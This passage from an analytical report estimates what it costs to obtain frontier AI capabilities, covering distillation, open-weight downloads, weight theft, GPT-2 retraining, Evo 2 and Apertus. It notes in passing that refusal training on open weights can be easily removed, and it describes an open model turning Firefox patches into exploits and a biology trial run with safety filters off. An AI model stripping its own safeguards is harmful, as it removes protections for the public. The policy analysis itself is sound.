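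The size of the student model also matters. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of several sizes, using 800,000 examples each time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. R1 itself scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%.

Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation lets a company approach the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation would make up for only part of that gap.

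That seems about right. A company that would have needed $100 million of computing may get by with $20 million or $30 million, but it still needs its own chips and engineers. A small group with $3,000 can give an existing open model a narrow skill that a stronger model has. How much this matters depends largely on the skill. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that imitation is known to degrade badly over long tasks, and a serious cyberattack is a long task.

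### Downloading or stealing the finished model

The cheapest way to follow another developer is to use a model whose weights are already public instead of training one. The download is free no matter how much the model cost to develop, so the user pays only to adapt and run it.

A small company can afford the hardware to run a leading open model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a standard server holds eight of them, so two servers can hold the model with memory left over for running it. At the $40,000 per chip used earlier, the chips for two servers cost $640,000. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need three servers, or $960,000. Storing the parameters in eight bits would raise the cost to $960,000 for V4-Pro and $1.6 million for Kimi K3.

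Few users need to buy servers, because they can rent them. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the two servers for V4-Pro cost $44 an hour, or about $32,000 a month. A smaller model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip.

A user who doesn't mind a hosting company seeing the requests can pay by the token. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the cost of a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

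The cost of adapting a model varies widely. The s1 run cost $14, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 cost $294,000. Removing safeguards is among the cheaper adaptations. AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the safeguards on the open models it tested did little to stop it. The developer can't monitor a private copy or take it back.

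Some actors will want a closed model, which they would have to steal. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five levels of attacker, each with a maximum budget for a single operation. The limit is $1,000 for an amateur, $10,000 for a lone professional, $1 million for a criminal group, $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state agency, and $1 billion for a top-priority operation by such an agency.

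These budgets describe how capable an attacker is, not what a successful theft would cost, which depends on the developer's defences. They can still be roughly compared with the cost of development. The final run of Grok 4 cost about $490 million at rental prices, so an agency with $10 million would be spending about a fiftieth of that. The top budget is about twice the cost of the run, but only a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The budgets are also marginal costs, because a state agency already has infrastructure and access built up over decades. An entrant with $1 billion and no such history could not buy the same chance of success.

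A thief can also take the knowledge behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this knowledge is harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can pass some of it on. For a company that already has chips, it could be worth more than a set of weights, because it could spare the company some of the experiments that take up most of a developer's research computing.

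### How dangerous could a downloaded model be made?

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become by trying to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered versions still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

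OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company used its own "field-leading" training methods for the attempt. Most attackers would have less skill and computing power, so the result is reassuring about gpt-oss at the time. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, since the study contributed to its decision to release the models. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so withholding gpt-oss would have made little difference.

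Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about $9 million at 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. In the study, OpenAI had the model, the staff and the chips, and still could not turn it into a High-risk model with further training. Fine-tuning may be cheap, but an attacker who starts from a weak model can't count on it to compensate for that weakness.

The attacker can wait for a stronger model, though, and developers have since released stronger ones. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, gpt-oss-120b scores 141, o3 scores 147, and Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152. The index doesn't measure biological or cyber risk directly, but o3's capability is no longer an upper limit on what people can download.

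### How long the wait is

| Comparison | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable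 than the strongest closed American models.

The longer lag on AISI's simulated attacks would fit the view that distillation is poor at transferring the ability to do long tasks. This evidence is weak, because AISI ran fewer of these tests and couldn't tell whether the models got stuck for lack of cyber skills or for lack of persistence.

The most recent estimate of the gap in cyber abilities is six to seven months. AISI measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed somewhat. Open models have also become more useful in practice, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They think nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

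The next few months will test the estimated lag of six to seven months. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If the estimate holds, open models will match them in October or November, but AISI cautions that it can't predict from its results whether open developers will reproduce those jumps.

For someone who intends to download a model, these months matter more than any training cost. An ability that only a company with billions of dollars can create becomes available about half a year later to anyone who can rent a few servers. A tax on chips would add little to that person's costs. It would help only if it slowed the few companies that train strong models and give them away, or if those companies stopped giving them away. Epoch AI observes that Alibaba already keeps its best models closed,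 and that Meta has changed its mind more than once about giving its models away.

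## GPT-2 retrained: the falling cost of a fixed capability

Anyone who would rather train a model than download one can also wait, because training a model to a given level of ability tends to get cheaper every year. The language model GPT-2 is a well-documented example. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and at first withheld the largest version because it feared misuse. Training that version cost about $43,000. By March 2026, someone renting a server could train a model with a slightly higher average test score for $43.

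### From $43,000 to $43

Most of the figures come from Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, who has retrained GPT-2 several times as a public project.

| Run | Hardware | Hours | Rent per hour | Cost | Test score (GPT-2: 0.2565) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 | $28 | $672 | None reported |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 | 0.2585 |
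| Early March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 | $24 | $48 | 0.2571, mean of seven runs |
| 9 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.80 | $24 | $43 | 0.2690, mean of five runs |

The original price is the least certain. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy reconstructs it from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on Hugging Face. 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the same rate of $256 an hour but treats the length of the run as unknown. It also gives no score for the 2024 model, so readers can't tell from it how well the $672 copy performed.

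The 2026 figures are easier to check. They come from nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source program for training language models. Its *Leaderboard* gives 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for the January run. To do that much computing in 3.04 hours, eight H100s had to run at about 50% utilization, which is high but believable for a single server whose chips never wait for data from other machines.

The test, called CORE, combines 22 benchmarks into one somewhat noisy score. When Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times, three of the models scored below GPT-2. The 1.80-hour version beats GPT-2 by a wider margin. Models with the same average score can still differ in what they do well, and nanochat is trained on carefully filtered text that may suit these benchmarks better than the web pages used to train GPT-2. Karpathy compares talking to the $43 model to talking to a kindergartener.

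### What the $43 leaves out

Every cost in the table is the rental cost of one successful final run. Buying eight H100s would cost $320,000 at the earlier price of $40,000 each. The table's costs also exclude Karpathy's labour, and the 2026 times exclude testing the model. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes an earlier attempt by someone who used chips donated by Google and had never worked with this kind of model. He estimated that he spent 200 hours on it, which would cost about $30,000 at the $330,000 a year assumed for GPT-4's developers.

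The experiments behind the recipe cost far more than the run. Karpathy borrowed many of his improvements from a public contest to train a smaller version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In a related contest, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents used about 14,000 chip-hours and 10,000 runs to reduce the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. At nanochat's $3 per chip-hour, that 2% improvement would cost $42,000, almost as much as the original GPT-2, though Prime Intellect's marginal cost was much lower because it used idle chips. The contestants publish their code, so others can use these improvements for free.

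The price of reproducing GPT-2 rises when chip rental prices rise, unless the training recipe keeps improving. The 1.80-hour recipe takes 14.4 chip-hours. At the one-year contract prices that SemiAnalysis reported for H100s, it would have cost $24 to run in October 2025 and $34 in March 2026.

### Two prices that move in opposite directions

3DTested put both the $672 for GPT-2 and $100 million for GPT-4 in one headline, and added that training at the leading edge wasn't getting cheaper. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached it, even though the cost of the best model of the year has risen about 2.4-fold annually as developers spend more to reach new levels.

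Prices at two dates are also available for a few other fixed capabilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives them for two of these capabilities.

| Capability | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs | Over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-3's performance | $4.6 million (2020) | A tenth as much (2022) | 3.2-fold |
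| GPT-2's performance | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (January 2026) | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-4's performance or better | About $80 million (2023) | $5.6 million, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 4.5-fold |

The last row compares estimated rental costs at the two models' release dates. V3 was better than GPT-4, so training a model that only matched GPT-4 would have cost less. The GPT-3 row relies on a claim by the company that offered the cheaper training. The four cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that a 2.5- to 4.5-fold fall in cost per year is normal.

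### Cheaper chips, better methods and better data

Pilz and colleagues split the fall in cost into two parts. Hardware price performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a developer needs to reach a given performance. They report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, or 1.41-fold a year. Epoch AI's newest figure is slightly faster, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 1.48-fold, a year.

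At the newer rate, computing gets about 15 times cheaper over seven years. The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell 600-fold by January 2026, which leaves a factor of about 39, or 1.7-fold a year, for everything else. Karpathy credits better training algorithms and data, as well as software that makes fuller use of the chips.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, tested model designs and data separately. It trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, starting with GPT-2's design and an open imitation of its data. Newer data alone cut the computing needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer designs alone cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 1.57-fold a year, close to the 1.7-fold left over for GPT-2. Similarly, a change of dataset accounted for most of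 nanochat's drop from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

Estimates based on larger models tend to be much higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the required computing halves about every eight months, a widely used figure equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

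Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three similar estimates, including Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, describe different things. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running finished models.

### Savings that appear only at large scale

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones to see how much more computing it needed. Most of the changes had saved less than a factor of two. After adding published estimates for other innovations, they could account for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold.

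Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. By Epoch AI's reading, it needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by extending the trend to the scale of notable models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

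If that is right, large developers have gained far more from new methods than small developers have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have saved less than a decade of better chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that, as a result, the same innovations can improve a large model more than a small one when developers' budgets stay fixed.

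*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown. That seems too strong, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, and didn't test the effects of data or post-training. The speed contest also fits the theory poorly, because its 31-fold gain in under two years came on a model with only 124 million parameters. However, contestants measured time instead of FLOP and tuned everything to one target, and METR doubts that results at that size carry over to models a thousand times larger.

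If new methods save more at larger scales, the cost of matching a dangerous model would fall quickly at first and more slowly by the time it came within reach of a small group. A company trying to match a recent frontier model works at a scale where new methods save a lot. As the model gets cheaper to match, later followers need less computing power, so the next improvements save them less.

### When is a million dollars enough?

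If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a constant factor r each year, two formulas describe the wait:

cost after t years = starting cost / r^t

years until a budget suffices = ln(starting cost / budget) / ln(r)

If the cost falls fourfold each year, a $100 million run costs $25 million after one year, $1.6 million after three and $0.1 million after five. An actor with $1 million can afford it after ln(100) / ln(4), or 3.3 years. The older estimates together imply the same rate. In those estimates, computing per dollar doubles every two years, or 1.41 times a year, and better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold cut each year. Together they cut the cost by a factor of 1.41 × 2.83 = 4 a year.

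| Assumed fall per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Wait until $1 million suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (better chips only) | $67 million | $30 million | $13 million | 11.4 years |
| 2.5-fold (GPT-2's record) | $40 million | $6.4 million | $1.0 million | 5.0 years |
| 4-fold | $25 million | $1.6 million | $0.1 million | 3.3 years |
| 15-fold (Epoch AI's best guess, with better chips) | $6.7 million | $30,000 | $130 | 1.7 years |

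The $130 is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extrapolate a high rate over many years. Epoch AI has a similar worry about its own figure, because a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs are not that different.

These dates are for the final run alone. If experiments bring the total cost to between 1.2 and 10 times that of the final run, the range used for V3, the wait becomes 3.5 to 5.0 years when training costs fall fourfold a year. Salaries don't fall at that rate, so they eventually become the larger expense. After five years, one engineer at $330,000 would cost more than three times as much as the run.

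The choice of cost measure affects estimates of when an actor could build a model more than estimates of whether it eventually could. Buying GPT-4's cluster cost about twenty times the amortized cost of its training run. If costs fall fourfold each year, they take 2.2 years to fall by a factor of twenty, and at GPT-2's slower rate they take 3.3 years. A government that used the wrong measure could therefore be several years off in predicting when a certain kind of actor would be able to build a model.

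### Why leaders meet new dangers first

Falling costs help the richest developers as well as the poorest. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in computing, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Over time, better hardware improves f_h and better methods improve f_a. These improvements have an access effect (a given level of performance requires less money) and a performance effect (a given budget buys more performance).

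In one thought experiment, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget, and none can initially build a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the investor becomes able to build one first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the investor has a more capable model. If X is dangerous, the investor faces the danger first and the individual last.

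Pilz and colleagues first assume that all three have the same methods and can use only what they train themselves, then relax these assumptions. Leaders have been increasing their budgets, keeping their best methods secret and designing their own chips, all of which extend their lead. A performance ceiling shrinks it. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and poorer developers catch up.

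A developer can be the first to build a capability without being the first to notice it. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer that tests carelessly may release a dangerous model and leave its users to discover the danger. They want governments to require thorough testing by the largest developers and to receive early warning of the results.

### Does the leaders' lead protect anyone?

Followers reach a dangerous level of performance once their budgets are large enough, however far the leader has gone in the meantime. If the leader spent $500 million to reach that level and a follower has $5 million, the follower must wait 3.3 years if the cost falls fourfold a year, or 5.0 years if it falls at GPT-2's rate. Training costs alone can't delay the follower any longer than that, and open-weight models have recently cut the wait to months. Pilz and colleagues foresaw that followers could gain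 access through open-weight models or theft.

Until others catch up, the lead can provide better tools for defence. In cybersecurity, a leader's model could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But someone still has to fix the flaws, and users have to install the fixes. In the Firefox test described earlier, GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to find where to attack. Pilz and colleagues add that automated defences may need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which governments may be reluctant to allow.

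A better model may not help against a biological attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Here they put more hope in controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which work the same way however good the attacker's model is. If neither defence nor these controls are enough, they think governments may have to restrict the development of the models themselves. A voluntary pause by the leading developers would only work for a while, because the access effect would keep adding developers who could break it.

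So the lead helps mainly where defenders can act within months. Its value also depends on the danger appearing first in expensive general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues expect that in most cases, but they mention specialised biological models as an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is a little over twice the computing used in nanochat's January run, and would cost about $170 at the same speed and rental price.

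## Evo 2: a cheap model in a hazardous field

Evo 2 has a much broader range of uses than AlphaFold, which does one narrow job, but it was also cheap compared with the leading language models. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, released it in February 2025 with Nvidia and researchers at several universities. It is a language model for DNA that treats each nucleotide, or letter of the genetic code, as a token and learns to predict the next one. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in a breast cancer gene were harmless and which might cause disease. It can also write new stretches of DNA.

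Tools like this help researchers develop treatments, but some could also help an attacker. A biological tool could help experts do things that nobody could do before. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* separates this danger from the more familiar worry that a chatbot will teach novices what experts already know.

### Pricing the final run

The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is two-thirds of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

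*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 2,048 H100s, a model of this size reached at most 34% of each chip's peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At that rate each chip performs 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes 1.8 million chip-hours and costs $3.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the one-year contract prices that SemiAnalysis reported, it would have cost $3.1 million in October 2025 and $4.3 million in March 2026.

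The true cost is probably higher. At 34% utilization, 2,048 chips would finish training in 37 days, but Arc says it took several months. Three months on all 2,048 chips would be 4.4 million chip-hours, or $8.8 million, and would imply 14% utilization. Some of that time may have gone to interruptions or to training the smaller version of the model.

Arc used as many chips as DeepSeek did for V3. *Near-Lossless Model Compression* prices a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $350,000, in a discussion of what it takes to run the smaller Evo 2 on very long sequences.

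 At that 2025 paper's prices, the 256 servers in the cluster would cost $64 million to $90 million.

### Data, staff and laboratory tests

The training data came from public databases, so Arc could download it for free. Nvidia's *arc / evo2-40b* (2025), a description of the model for users, explains how the team cleaned it. For animals, plants and other complex organisms, they started with 16,704 genomes containing about 10.7 trillion nucleotides. Removing near-duplicates and poor-quality stretches left 15,032 genomes and 7 trillion nucleotides. An estimate of Arc's own spending would leave out the sequencing, which other laboratories had already paid for.

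Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, concludes that the amount and quality of data seem to limit progress in the field more than computing power does. Epoch AI suspects that computing power matters even less for the abilities most open to misuse.

Arc also had help that would be hard to buy. Nvidia's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* explains that Arc got access to the cluster through a partnership with Nvidia, whose engineers worked on the model. Arc may therefore have paid well below the rental price. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spent part of a sabbatical on the project.

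The Evo 2 paper has about 60 authors. If each spent a fifth of a year on the project, at the $330,000 a year assumed for GPT-4's developers, their time cost about $4 million, though academic pay is usually lower. The computing used for experiments is harder to estimate. In one comparison, Ku and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter designs on 400 billion nucleotides each, which together took 3% as much computing as the final run. The table uses Cottier and colleagues' range, which puts total computing, including experiments, at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

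| Item | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for a run on idle chips | Marginal | $0.2 million to $0.5 million |
| Final run | Rental | $3.6 million to $8.8 million |
| Final run, experiments and staff | Full-stack, without data or laboratory work | $8 million to $40 million |
| The cluster's servers | Acquisition | $64 million to $90 million |

Laboratory tests are an additional expense. *Evo 2* (Arc Institute, 2026) describes viruses that infect only bacteria, which the team designed using a version of the model trained further for the purpose. The team tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. Biologists have to make each design to find out what it does, whereas checking a language model's answer to a mathematics problem costs its developer almost nothing.

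A follower can skip nearly all of these costs, because Arc released the model's weights, code and training data. Nvidia tested the 40-billion-parameter version on two H100s, which rent for about $5 an hour.

### How dangerous is Evo 2 itself?

Evo 2 probably isn't a dangerous model in the sense used here. Arc left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. It then confirmed that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, and that the model's output was "effectively random" when it was used to write proteins from harmful viruses. Arc ran these tests itself. Epoch AI also warns that when weights are public, further training can restore an ability that filtering the data removed.

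Many other developers take no such precautions. Only 3.2% of the models in Epoch AI's survey have any documented safeguards, and the share falls to 1.4% without the frontier language models. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment that put 13 of 57 leading tools in the highest category of concern.

### A lower compute line for biology

The American government once tried to account for cheap biological models. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. At Evo 2's estimated cost per operation, training a model at the general threshold would cost $160 million to $400 million, and training one at the biological threshold would cost $160,000 to $400,000. Evo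 2 used about 22 times the biological threshold and about 1/45 of the general one.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written soon after the order, found one model above the lower threshold, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train the largest protein language models had grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the threshold amount would cross it in less than two years.

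The word "primarily" left a gap. Epoch AI pointed out that the data used to train a general language model with 10^25 FLOP could include every known protein sequence and still be mostly ordinary text. Only the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then apply, so the developer would not have to report the model, even if it matched a smaller biological model above the 10^23 threshold.

The biological threshold was too high to cover some specialised models. AlphaFold took 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of that level. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would have covered training runs that cost less than $200, and universities produce most of the documented models in biology. More computing also doesn't reliably make a model better at a particular task. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a comparison in which general DNA models did worse than specialised ones at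 predicting how active genes are, although further training might eliminate the difference.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2.

### Rules for materials, data and abilities

The executive order also addressed biological risk by creating a screening rule for synthetic DNA used in federally funded research, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains. The idea outlived the order, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes the Trump administration's version. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the plan calls for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' word. But a rule tied to federal funding doesn't cover every buyer.

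Other proposals focus on a tool's abilities or training data. RAND's index rates abilities directly, so a cheap model can rank as high as an expensive one. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher suggests tiers of access, with the data most open to misuse reserved for legitimate scientists. If data is the main bottleneck, restricting it could hinder an attacker more than higher chip prices would.

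Restrictions would do little about data that is already public. People have downloaded Evo 2's training set more than 48,000 times, and 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey share their training data. Restrictions would also slow useful research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that suppressing these abilities indiscriminately would sacrifice protective work on vaccines and diagnostics. It also asks whether anyone can verify compliance, since models and biological designs are much harder to track than nuclear weapons material.

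### From a model to an attack

A design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it. That takes a laboratory, materials, skill and time, and most attempts may fail. A simple formula separates these costs from the cost of the model:

expected cost of harm = cost of obtaining the model + cost per attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

The formula assumes that all attempts cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, and it ignores the risk of getting caught. The first term is close to zero for an open-weight model, but the model can still matter a great deal through the second term if it makes attempts cheaper or more likely to succeed.

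*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on how general language models affect that second term. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resembled making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

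Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Across both groups, participants had about 2,650 scheduled laboratory hours for every person who finished.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group also got through. Pooling the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If attempts cost the same with or without AI, the central estimate implies a 30% cut in the second term of the formula, and the ends of the range imply a 35% increase and a 62% cut.

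### What the trial leaves open

The trial is good evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes it weak evidence that the models had no effect.

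The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the steps into one continuous project. Even so, about 94% failed to complete the core tasks.

The result may not hold for newer models. Participants struggled with tasks that required the AI to analyse sequences or recommend materials, because its answers were often wrong. Better models could avoid those mistakes without improving anyone's manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit on computer-based biology problems, which involve no manual work. AI raised novices' accuracy on them from about 5%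 to over 17%.

The trial also can't show how much AI helps experts, because its participants were novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which the novices often couldn't do. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and those who used it more did no better at growing cells. The trial tested general language models, so its results don't apply to specialised design tools like Evo 2.

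### Which barrier stops whom?

People who worry about specialised models have a strong case against rules based on cost. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that biological design tools need less computing power than leading language models, so a regulator who looks only at computing power may notice a risky tool too late. ACHS (2026), a health security centre in Asia, adds that developers can build many such tools with modest computing power and open data. The wider argument over whether computing power is a useful sign of risk depends mostly on general models, whose abilities are more closely linked to it.

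Others reply that getting the model was never the main obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against equating what a model can do on a computer with an intention to cause harm or a workable plan. The trial supports this for novices. Someone who can't do the laboratory work gains little from a free design tool, so making the tool cost millions would add little protection.

The reply is less convincing for a trained team with a working laboratory. The team has already paid for its laboratory and training, much as an established AI developer has already paid for its chips, so it needs only time and materials, including those used in failed attempts. A tool that proposed better designs could mean fewer failures, and the team could afford to train a fairly large model if no suitable one were available. Far fewer people are in this position, but GovAI's warning about experts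 concerns them, and a compute threshold set for frontier language models would not cover their tools.

The line between the two groups may also shift. NTI reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now turn a researcher's general instructions into working biological analyses, so specialised tools take less computing skill to use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists automated laboratories, so far limited to narrow, well-defined procedures, among its near-term concerns. Such automation would reduce the need for the manual skill that most of the trial's participants lacked, but users would still have to obtain materials, and suppliers could still screen their orders.

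## Switzerland and China: computing for states that can buy chips and states that cannot

Arc could train Evo 2 because Nvidia gave it access to a cluster. A state that wants its own model also needs a cluster, and the price depends on whether anyone will sell or rent it the chips. Switzerland can buy from Nvidia like any other customer, but China can't because the American government requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips there.

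### What Apertus took to train

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on Alps, CSCS's public supercomputer in Lugano, and published the training data and code along with the weights.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 and a third as much as GPT-4. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. That implies the chips averaged about 32% of their peak speed.

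The figure of 6 million chip-hours leaves out failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Now that the system works properly, the team thinks it could repeat the training in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The chips would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

### Four prices for the same 90 days

CSCS publishes its accounts, so readers can compare a public institution's own costs with the market price. The table uses the 8.8 million chip-hours, an assumed exchange rate of $1.25 per Swiss franc, and an assumed machine life of four years.

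| What is being priced | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Marginal | $0.7 million to $1.2 million |
| A share of the machine | Amortized | $2.9 million |
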